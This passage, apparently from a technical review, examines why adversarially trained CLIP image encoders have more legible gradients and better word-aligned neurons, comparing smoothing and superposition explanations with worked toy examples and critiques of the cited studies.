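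These mixtures can lead CLIP to misclassify images. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong class and used an image generator to add the corresponding objects to a picture. When they tried to make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated images fooled it, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. The averages for the other four pairs of classes were between 5.3 and 8.0. The pictures contain ordinary objects instead of pixel noise, so resistance to small perturbations might not prevent these errors.

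Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, counted concepts per direction. They used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Their directions were not neurons. They took the matrix of text embeddings for ImageNet's classes and computed its singular vectors, a set of perpendicular directions in the embedding space. For each direction and concept, they then:

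1. collected equal numbers of images with and without the concept;
2. measured how far each image's embedding extends along the direction;
3. counted the concept if this measurement separated the two groups with an average precision of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

The average was 3 concepts per direction for OpenAI's ResNet-50 and 16 for a ViT-B/16 trained on a dataset of about two billion image-text pairs. Most CLIP models had more than 10. (Crabbé and colleagues call some of these models robust, but they mean robust to distribution shift.)

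The count probably overstates polysemanticity because it treats related concepts as separate. In both of the OpenAI vision transformers described, the top three concepts for the most prominent direction were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". A direction that responds to a regular pattern of spots or holes could match all three and still have one meaning. Singular vectors, like neurons, need not correspond to the features CLIP learned.

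### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

To find out whether adversarial training makes neurons easier to interpret, Gong and colleagues used two methods that assign a concept to each neuron. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks where in an image a neuron is active. In its original form it has five steps:

1. Run the network on the Broden images, many of which have labels for individual regions.
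2. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above that level.
4. For each concept, compute the mask overlap (shared area divided by total area) of the marked and labelled regions.
5. Assign the neuron the concept with the largest overlap, and call the neuron a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

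This works only for concepts that someone has labelled. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the labels with a CLIP model's scores, so it can use any word. Gong and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the Broden images and record one activation per image for neuron $k$. This gives a list $A_k$.
2. Use a pretrained CLIP model to score every image against each of the 20,000 most common English words. This gives a list $S_c$ for each word $c$.
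3. Compare $A_k$ with every $S_c$ and assign the neuron the word whose list is most similar.

The neuron's alignment score is the similarity for that best word,

$$\text{alignment}_k=\max_c\;\mathrm{sim}(A_k,S_c).$$

Network Dissection asks whether the neuron is active in the right place, whereas CLIP-Dissect asks whether it is active on the right images.

### Concept detectors after adversarial fine-tuning

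Gong and colleagues report that AFT raised the number of concept detectors in CLIP's image encoder from 42 to 159. They do not say which layer they examined or what threshold they used for this count. The threshold matters because the procedure they describe assigns every neuron its best-matching word, even when the match is poor.

When detectors are counted using a fixed threshold, a moderate improvement in alignment scores can multiply the count. If the count covers the 768 numbers in the class token of ViT-B/16, the share of detectors rose from 5.5% to 20.7%. If the scores followed a bell curve of constant width, a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations would produce that increase, which would be a real change but a smaller one than the near-quadrupling suggests.

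They computed the alignment scores for the class token in the last layer. The distribution of scores moved upwards after AFT in ResNet-50, ViT-B and ViT-L, and the improvement tended to be larger in the more complex networks. A small amount of fine-tuning was enough to improve the scores. They also used Network Dissection to examine a single example, a "cat" neuron in the second-to-last layer of ViT-B, and their pictures show its activation more concentrated on the cats after AFT.

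The neurons' alignment with single words improved with the training budget up to 4/255 and then stopped improving, even though the gradients in the pictures Gong and colleagues show became sparser still at 8/255.

A higher alignment score does not establish that the neurons have become less polysemantic, because the score uses only the best word and ignores every other concept that activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds equally to ships and to cars, with some random variation from image to image. Let the ship signal and the car signal each have variance 1 and the random variation have variance $\sigma^2$, all independent. The neuron's correlation with "ship" is

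$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma^2=2$, this is 0.50. Removing the random variation raises it to 0.71, although the neuron still responds to cars as much as to ships. A neuron that responded only to ships but had the original variation would score 0.58. CLIP-Dissect can use similarity measures other than correlation, but any measure based only on the best match has this weakness.

Adversarial training might well reduce this kind of variation, since it suppresses responses to fine pixel patterns that differ between images of the same thing. Alignment could therefore have risen because the encoder became smoother, even if its neurons are as mixed as before. The neurons may also have become less mixed. Counting how many unrelated words match each neuron before and after AFT would help to show whether they did.

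Using CLIP as the judge causes further problems. A neuron that responded to both meanings of an ambiguous word such as "crane" could match the word well and count as a good detector. Comparisons between CLIP and other networks are also doubtful, because CLIP's neurons may partly share the judge's errors. This applies to Gong and colleagues' finding that standard CLIP's neurons matched words better than those of a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The bias matters less when comparing standard and robust CLIP. If the judge is a standard CLIP model, its errors should be more like the standard encoder's, which would tend to hide an improvement from AFT instead of creating one.

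### Scoring how focused a neuron is

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* defines the MonoSemanticity score by the similarity between the images that activate a neuron, without naming any concepts.

A separate image encoder, the judge, supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. The neuron's activations are rescaled so that its lowest value over all images becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

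$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

A pair counts heavily only if both images activate the neuron strongly. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but that version could not produce the scores of up to 1.00 that it reports for neurons active on few images.)

In one study, 71 participants compared the images that most activated each of two neurons and chose the more focused set. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79.0% of 1,000 comparisons. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, little better than chance.

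The score works better for the entries of a sparse autoencoder than for CLIP's own neurons. When DINOv2 was used to measure image similarity, the best and worst original neurons in each tested layer of ViT-L/14 all scored about 0.01. These neurons probably differ in how focused they are, but the rescaling hides it. An ordinary neuron's activation varies around a middle value, so a typical image gets a weight near 0.5. If activations over 50,000 images follow a bell curve, an image three standard deviations above the mean counts about 1.7 times as much as a typical one. The score is then close to the average similarity between any two images in the dataset. An autoencoder entry is zero for most images, so those images drop out of its average.

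Scores also depend heavily on the judge. The same original neurons average about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a CLIP ViT-B. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, traced this to how close together the judge's embeddings are. The mean cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores followed the same order, whichever model the autoencoder was meant to explain. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean a focused neuron with one judge and an entirely unselective one with another.

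Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge. It describes each image by the set $B_n$ of autoencoder entries that are active for it, and compares two images by the share of active entries they have in common:

$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}.$$

An entry's score is the average of this quantity over pairs of images that activate it. An entry for bird wings should score high, because its images also tend to activate entries for beaks and feathers. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the new score's correlation with the MonoSemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The correlation varied more for CLIP. The new score measures every entry against the other entries of the same autoencoder, so scores from two autoencoders, one trained on standard CLIP and one on robust CLIP, would not automatically be on the same scale.

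Neither study scored a TeCoA or FARE encoder, although other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on robust networks of other types. A fair comparison of robust and standard encoders would need the same judge for both, preferably one unrelated to CLIP, and autoencoders matched in sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Differences in these autoencoder settings can change the score severalfold. On the last layer of standard CLIP, autoencoders that used about one active entry per image had a mean MonoSemanticity score of 0.37 but captured 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With about 50 active entries, they captured 74.9%, and the mean score fell to 0.07.

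## The first explanation: robust training smooths the response to input changes

Adversarial training limits the size of the input gradient, even though no gradient appears in its objective. For a perturbation $\delta$ small enough that the loss $L$ is nearly linear,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)\cdot\delta.$$

As with CLIP's similarity score, an attacker can then raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget and $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In general,

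$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Training against the worst perturbation is roughly the same as training on clean images with an added penalty on the $q$-norm of the gradient, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm.

The effect is large. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient in public ImageNet classifiers. The norm was 3,892 for a standard Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained one.

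Shrinking the gradient doesn't by itself make it more legible, though, because the pictures are rescaled and don't show its overall size. A full explanation also needs a reason why the noise would shrink more than the rest of the gradient.

### The penalty in FARE and AFT

FARE's loss is the squared distance between the embedding of the perturbed image and the original embedding of the clean one. As long as the clean embedding has hardly moved, this distance is close to its minimum at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is almost zero and the attacker's gain comes from the next term of the expansion:

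$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2\approx\|J\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the maximum is $\varepsilon^2 s^2$, where $s$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. The gradient of the score for any caption has the form $J^\top v$, so its length is at most $s\|v\|_2$. Training that lowers $s$ therefore lowers the ceiling on the gradient for every caption at once, although FARE never uses a caption. FARE's $\ell_\infty$ budget changes the norms but not the argument.

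Gong and colleagues derived a more specific penalty for AFT, starting from the version of their loss that includes a caption $t$. Their linear approximation turns the attacker's gain into a penalty on the gradient of a smoothed score:

$$\tilde g=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\psi(t)\cdot\phi(x+z)\big],\qquad \text{penalty}=\varepsilon\sum_i H_\eta(\omega\tilde g_i).$$

The vector $\tilde g$ is the average gradient over copies of the image with random noise $z$, which researchers call SmoothGrad. The factor $\omega$ is the difference between the fine-tuned encoder's smoothed score and the original score. If it were zero, this first-order penalty would vanish, so Gong and colleagues add the noise partly to keep training from getting stuck at the original weights. $H_\eta$ is the Huber function:

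$$H_\eta(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^2}{2\eta} & \text{if }|u|\le\eta,\\[4pt] |u|-\dfrac{\eta}{2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For large entries, the penalty grows linearly with $|u|$, which favours a gradient with a few large entries over one with many small ones. Gong and colleagues say this is why AFT makes gradients sparse. But below $\eta$ the penalty is quadratic and doesn't favour sparsity. Their default $\eta$ is 1/255, or about 0.004, while the effect of attacks on standard CLIP's scores suggests that a typical gradient entry is around 0.0001. If so, most entries fall in the quadratic range, and the Huber function may not be what makes the gradients sparse.

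Gong and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the linear approximation. If $\delta_1$ is the attacker's best perturbation in the true problem and $\delta_2$ the best one in the linear problem, then

$$\frac{\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|}{\|\delta_1\|}\le\frac{5}{2\mu\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu=\eta/\varepsilon$ measures the curvature of the penalty on the perturbation. With the default settings, $\sigma=1/255$ and $\mu=1/4$, the right-hand side is about 650,000. Even setting $\delta_2=0$ would give a relative error of only 1, so the bound is not useful at these settings. Reducing the bound to 1 with the same $\mu$ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness. The approximation may still be good in practice, but showing that requires experiments.

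### Why the noise shrinks first

An invented example shows how a penalty on the whole gradient can remove mainly noise. Suppose that an image has only two values. Across the data, $x_1$ varies by about 1, while $x_2$ is never larger than 0.001 in either direction. Consider the functions

$$f(x)=x_1+50x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x)=x_1.$$

On the data, $f$ and $h$ differ by at most 0.05. Their gradients are $(1,50)$ and $(1,0)$, respectively, so a picture of $f$'s gradient would show almost only $x_2$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 can change $f$ by about 5 but $h$ by only 0.1.

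Suppose also that the correct output is $x_1+50x_2$, so $x_2$ carries a little useful information. Training minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the gradient. Keeping the $x_2$ term adds $2{,}500\lambda$ to the penalty, while dropping it adds at most $0.05^2=0.0025$ to the squared error. Dropping it therefore lowers the total once $\lambda$ exceeds one millionth. At that point, dropping $x_1$ would reduce the penalty by only one millionth and ruin the predictions. The penalty weights all directions equally, but ignoring a direction adds much less error when the data vary little along it.

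*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* makes this argument for image classifiers in general. Around any photograph, natural images vary in a limited set of directions, such as a dog turning its head or the light growing warmer. These are the on-manifold directions, and the off-manifold directions are at right angles to them. The gradient splits into two perpendicular parts, so

$$\|g\|_2^2=\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2+\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2.$$

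The classifier needs $g_{\text{on}}$ to give different outputs for different natural images, but shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ does not reduce its accuracy on clean images. For a linear model whose data lie in a subspace, a penalty on the squared weights removes the off-manifold part completely. For deep networks, the paper offers this argument and experimental evidence but no rigorous proof.

The paper measures relative off-manifold robustness by adding random noise $u$ to an image and comparing the effect of the noise's off-manifold part with the effect of all of it:

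$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

For very faint noise, $\rho$ equals $\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2/\|g\|_2^2$. This equality is one of the paper's theorems and holds for any differentiable function with a nonzero gradient, robust or not. In the two-value example, if $x_2$ is the off-manifold direction, $\rho$ is $2{,}500/2{,}501$ for $f$ and 0 for $h$. A low $\rho$ and a gradient that lies mostly on the manifold are therefore the same property. The explanation also needs evidence that robust training produces this property and that people find the resulting gradients legible.

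### Measuring off-manifold sensitivity

The main experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained different versions with adversarial training, randomised smoothing or a gradient penalty, each at many strengths. They estimated the on-manifold directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They then added noise of a fixed size, either on or off the estimated manifold, and measured how much the class probabilities changed.

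With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robust training grew stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This order would be expected if robust training first reduces the sensitivity that matters least for accuracy.

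To score legibility, the study used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to estimate what change would make each image more probable for its class. It then compared this estimate with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees fairly well with human judgement. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Excessively robust classifiers on 64-by-64 ImageNet images showed the same decline. The decline occurs because too much smoothing also removes the response to visible content.

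Both measurements use approximations, because the true manifold and the ideal gradient are unknown. But the two curves come from different tools (an autoencoder and a diffusion model), so an error in one tool is unlikely to explain why the curves match. The experiments did not include CLIP, and robust CLIP's gradients could start to get worse at a quite different perturbation budget.

Even a gradient that lies on the manifold could highlight the wrong content, because natural images also vary in their backgrounds. The paper separates the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that is independent of the class. It proves that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true class probabilities, lie only along the signal. In a test on handwritten digits with an added letter "A" as the distractor, a standard network was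 already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network was much more selective.

That result need not conflict with the finding of Moayeri and colleagues that robust ResNets were relatively more sensitive to the background. The letter "A" was unrelated to the digit by design, whereas the background of a real photograph often helps to predict the class, as water does for a boat. With CLIP, it is even harder to separate relevant content from background, since a caption can describe the water as easily as the boat. Smoothing can explain why the gradient shows visible content, but not which visible content it shows.

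### Gradient penalties without adversarial examples

If smoothing causes legible gradients, then smoothing a network without adversarial examples should produce them too. The most direct test is to add the gradient penalty to the training objective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B only on clean ImageNet photographs, minimising a weighted sum of the classification loss and $\|\nabla L\|_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm that bounds the attack. They report that the model's gradients resemble the input images and look similar to those of an adversarially trained Swin-B.

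As a numerical check, they measured the correlation between gradient strength and edge strength at each point of the image. The table shows the results, with accuracy in percent. The "edge alignment" model, discussed below, had a different objective that concerns only the gradient's direction.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Correlation of class gradient with image edges |
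|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 56.1 | +0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 | +0.61 |

The gradient penalty reproduces the correlation with edges and more than 90% of the robustness from adversarial training. The two methods are even closer at smaller attack budgets, with 72.0% and 72.5% at 1/255. This is strong evidence that the first-order derivation captures most of what adversarial training does to these networks.

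Some differences remain. Adversarial training produced more gradient entries very close to zero, almost entirely in the green colour channel, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not establish why. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly reduced robustness. A correlation with edges is also weak evidence that a gradient is meaningful, because the edge map covers every object in the photograph, relevant or not, and a gradient that simply traced the photograph would correlate well with it.

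The penalty works only if gradient descent can minimise it. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached just 6.8% accuracy under attack with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero, but 30.0% with GELU, a similar function without the jump. Adversarial training gave 31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with GELU, so the activation mattered little for that method. The penalty's poor result with ReLU may explain why many earlier researchers thought gradient penalties were much worse than adversarial training.

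### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a network's output by its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)\big].$$

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with $\sigma=0.5$, half the range from black to full brightness, and averaged 20 noisy gradients at each optimisation step. The images resembled the target class but often lacked coherence. A "solar dish", for example, came out as several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce one complete object, while less noise scattered features of the class across the image.

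Ganz and Elad applied the same averaging to standard CLIP without changing its weights, which weakened the block pattern but made the gradients only somewhat more legible. The evidence is only pictures, but the experiment is informative because the encoder's features stayed the same. At least part of the illegibility must therefore come from how the output varies around each image, and removing that part does not require new features.

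Two simple functions illustrate a possible reason averaging helps only partly. The function $u+0.001\sin(10{,}000u)$ is nearly a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 multiplies the ripple by about four millionths, which leaves a slope of almost exactly 1. The function $x_1+50x_2$ has the same slope everywhere, so averaging over any amount of noise leaves its gradient at $(1,50)$. If standard CLIP's gradient contains both rapid ripples and steady slopes in off-manifold directions, averaging can remove only the ripples.

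Training on noisy images also removes the steady slopes. For a linear model with correct output $y$, the expected squared error on noisy images is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(f(x+z)-y)^2\big]=(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2,$$

which contains the gradient penalty again. Kaur and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images, while Ganz and Elad left CLIP's weights fixed. That difference could account for much of the gap between the two results. Another possible cause is that standard CLIP never learned to handle strong noise, so its average output on noisy copies may be a poor guide to the clean image.

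Ripples may come partly from the network's activation functions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks with rounded versions of ReLU and measured how much of the gradient consisted of fine detail. That share rose as the activation approached ReLU's sharp corner, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. But smooth activations are not enough, because the standard Swin-B has them and its gradients still look like noise.

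Mehrpanah and colleagues also point out that a picture made by averaging gradients explains a smoothed version of the network, not the original. Averaging can therefore give a legible picture of smoothed CLIP while the standard encoder that people use remains as easy to attack as before. Robust CLIP needs no smoothed substitute because training has changed its own gradient.

### Networks with a limited slope

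A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz classifier has a length of at most 1 everywhere, including far from the training images. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet et al., 2022) found that the gradients of such classifiers have little noise, concentrate on the essential parts of the image and agree unusually well with human explanations on ImageNet.

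Limiting the slope does not by itself make gradient pictures less noisy. Dividing the output of any network with a bounded slope by a large enough constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz but leaves its gradient pictures as noisy as before. The training loss must also reward large differences in output between classes, so that the network uses its limited slope on directions that separate real images.

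Serrurier and colleagues used a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For two classes, the basic form of this loss is minimized by the 1-Lipschitz function whose average output differs most between them. The optimal transport plan pairs images of one class with images of the other. Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient at an image encodes the direction of this plan and of the nearest adversarial example. The most efficient attack on such a network therefore moves an image towards images of the other class.

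### Why aligned gradients bring robustness

Training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients can also make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images with an extra loss term, the cosine distance between the classifier's gradient for each class and a target direction. Cosine distance does not depend on the gradient's length, so this term does not directly make the gradient smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. With targets taken from a diffusion model, accuracy under the same attack was 55.4%, compared with 60.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.6%, lower than the 86.8% for adversarial training.

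Much cruder targets also worked. Ganz and colleagues chose one training image per class and trained the gradient for "dog" to point from the current image towards the chosen dog. This gave 46.6% accuracy under attack. The edge alignment model of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which reached 35.0%, also trained only the gradient's direction, using a map of the image's edges as the target. It seems to be enough for targets to resemble image content more than noise, so they evidently don't have to be a good model of human perception.

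The split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts explains how a constraint on direction can reduce length. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and its on-manifold part, then

$$\|g\|_2=\frac{\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2}{\cos\theta}.$$

The data largely determine $\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2$, because the classifier must still distinguish between real images. Turning the gradient towards the manifold therefore shortens it as $\theta$ falls. In the two-value example, turning $(1,50)$ to $(1,0)$ keeps the response to $x_1$ and reduces the length from about 50 to 1. Conversely, penalizing the gradient's length turns it towards the manifold, because the easiest way to shorten the gradient is to remove its off-manifold part.

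Robustness and legibility are therefore probably two effects of one change, at least in image classifiers. Ganz and colleagues support this with a series of models in which a stronger alignment term made the image changes more meaningful and the models more robust. Adding the term to adversarial training also improved the results, so adversarial training alone had not fully aligned the gradients.

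### What the gradient reveals about the decision boundary

A related argument concerns the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of $x\cdot w$. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes its answer has length

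$$\frac{|x\cdot w|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\alpha|,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For a given image, the classifier is most robust when its gradient is proportional to the image itself. In this simple case, a robust classifier must have gradients that resemble its inputs.

Deep networks follow the rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with gradient penalties of increasing strength, and the median resemblance between image and gradient rose with the median robustness. On handwritten digits, the resemblance rose and then levelled off. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating this resemblance with interpretability. For example, the black background of a digit contributes nothing to $x\cdot w$, even if the absence of ink there distinguishes one digit from another.

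Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, attribute the interpretability of robust models to the shape of their decision boundaries. ("Normal" here means perpendicular.) The direction perpendicular to a nearby boundary is the change to the image that would alter the answer most directly. If the boundary is jagged, the gradient at the image may point in a quite different direction. A robust network has a smoother boundary, so its gradient is closer to the perpendicular and gives more accurate information about where its answer would change.

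Wang and colleagues then combined the directions perpendicular to several nearby decision boundaries into one saliency map. These maps were sharper and more concentrated, even for networks without robust training. The standard networks already contained some legible information that a single gradient did not show, as was also the case for standard CLIP in the constrained image optimisation.

A gradient can be small without being informative about nearby images. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs. They prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all smooth functions whose gradients stay below some limit. Such a function can have any permitted slope at one point and a different slope a tiny distance away. Gradients become informative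 if there is also a limit on how fast they can change.

The same work shows that gradients are also uninformative for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may have ripples, like the sine example, however small the ripples are. Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave image classifiers to future work. If something similar holds for images, it would be worth measuring both how large robust CLIP's gradient is and how quickly it changes direction between neighbouring images. Adversarial training plausibly reduces both, since it tests the model on perturbed versions of every training image as well as on the image itself.

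### What smoothing leaves unexplained

The gradient penalty favours inputs that vary a lot in the data over inputs that vary little, whether or not they are meaningful, so robust CLIP is not just standard CLIP with the noise removed. In the two-value example, $x_2$ was useful, but training dropped it. If $x_2$ were a faint petal texture that distinguished two species of flower, the smoother function could no longer tell them apart. On an unusual image with $x_2=1$, the two functions would differ by 50.

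Robust CLIP shows losses of this kind. With AFT, for example, accuracy on flower species fell with each increase in the perturbation budget, from 75.7% at 1/255 to 57.6% at 4/255. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could by itself lower accuracy on flowers, but the drop from one budget to the next must come mainly from the stronger adversarial training. A larger budget probably makes the encoder less sensitive to the fine detail that separates similar species.

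The forward-pass tests also suggest that robust training does more than remove noise, since noise removal alone would have left the embeddings of ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Image similarities computed from robust encoders matched human judgments noticeably better, so the encoders' responses to differences found in ordinary images must have changed. Smoothing could have caused this by reducing the weight of fine detail relative to shape and layout, but that would mean it changed which information in the image the encoder uses. The better match between single neurons and words could come from smoothing alone or from a real separation of concepts.

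Smoothness near the training photographs also doesn't guarantee useful gradients far from them, such as at the images that Croce and colleagues passed through when they optimised from grey. The encoder could in principle be smooth around every photograph and still give high scores to noise elsewhere, yet its gradients evidently stay useful over most of the path. Ganz and colleagues were similarly surprised that their classifiers had meaningful gradients well beyond the training images, although they had trained for aligned gradients only at those images.

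### A legible gradient from a polysemantic neuron

Legible gradients do not show that a network's neurons have become monosemantic. As a second invented example, let $c$ be a template image of a cat and $s$ a template of a ship, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Consider a neuron with the output

$$n(x)=\max(0,\;c\cdot x-1)+\max(0,\;s\cdot x-1).$$

At the image $x=3c$, the first term is $3-1=2$ and the second is 0, so the output is 2 and the gradient is $c$, a clean picture of a cat. At $x=3s$, the output is again 2 and the gradient is $s$, a clean picture of a ship. The neuron responds equally to two unrelated things, yet its gradient is legible at both images. Its output also doesn't change in any direction at right angles to both templates, so there is no noise for smoothing to remove.

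A neuron can also be specific to cats but have a gradient that looks like noise. Let $r$ be a noise pattern of length 1 that is almost absent from natural images, and consider a neuron with the output $\max(0,\;c\cdot x+50\,r\cdot x-1)$. Among photographs, it responds only to cats, but its gradient when active is $c+50r$, which looks like noise. Adversarial training could make this gradient legible by removing $r$, without making the neuron any more specific to cats.

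Gradients of the final score are even less informative about individual neurons. If we replaced the cat-and-ship neuron with a cat neuron and a ship neuron, and gave each the original's weight in the next layer, the network's outputs and input gradients would all stay the same. Saliency maps and optimised images based on the network's output therefore couldn't show whether it had one polysemantic neuron or two monosemantic ones.

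## The second explanation: robust training reduces superposition

The cat-and-ship neuron had a legible gradient because only one of its two terms was active for each image. Superposition makes this separation harder because features share directions in a layer, so a gradient that should concern only cats can also contain traces of ships, lamps and any other features that overlap with the cat feature. The second explanation is that adversarial training reduces this overlap, which makes both gradients and neurons cleaner.

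### How overlapping features help an attacker

Suppose a layer's output is $h=\sum_i a_if_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Reading feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$f_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j).$$

The sum is the interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, build their argument on it:

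1. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference is small, and the network can learn a negative bias that filters it out.
2. An attacker can nudge many features at once and choose the signs so that their contributions to feature $j$ add up to more than the bias can absorb.
3. The false reading then enters the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.
4. Ordinary training keeps the average interference low. Adversarial training has to keep the worst case low, which favours less overlap.
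5. With less overlap, a neuron can respond to one thing, with less noise.

Gorton and Lewis present the contrast between average and worst-case interference as an intuition and don't derive it formally.

For example, a model might represent three features in two dimensions, with 120 degrees between each pair of directions. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the readout of feature 1 is $x_1-0.5x_2-0.5x_3$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. An attacker who can change each $x_i$ by up to 0.1 can raise $x_1$ and lower the other two, moving the readout by $0.1+0.05+0.05=0.2$. With a third dimension, the three directions could be at right angles, and the readout would be $x_1$ alone and move by only 0.1. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the difference is smaller, about 0.12 against 0.1, because the attacker must divide the budget among the three strengths.

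The gradient of this readout is $(1,-0.5,-0.5)$, so it includes two features that the readout isn't meant to measure. If each $x_i$ measures how well an image matches a pattern $p_i$, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $p_1-0.5p_2-0.5p_3$. If the patterns were a cat, a ship and a lamp, the gradient would look like a cat overlaid with faint negatives of a ship and a lamp.

A large layer could have many more overlaps. If 1,000 other features each overlapped with "cat" by 0.05, and all the patterns were at right angles to one another, the unrelated patterns would contribute $1{,}000\times0.05^2=2.5$ to the squared length of the gradient, while the cat pattern would contribute only 1. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations look like noise because they mix many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

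The superposition explanation is compatible with the smoothing explanation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out that natural data does not activate features in the combinations an attacker uses. Perturbations that exploit interference will therefore usually be off-manifold.

### Vulnerability rises as superposition forms

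Elhage and colleagues tested the link in a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then rebuilds it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. Without superposition, the row of $W^{\top}W$ for the first feature is $(1,0,0,\dots)$. With superposition it is more like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, and every $\epsilon$ gives an attacker another input to use.

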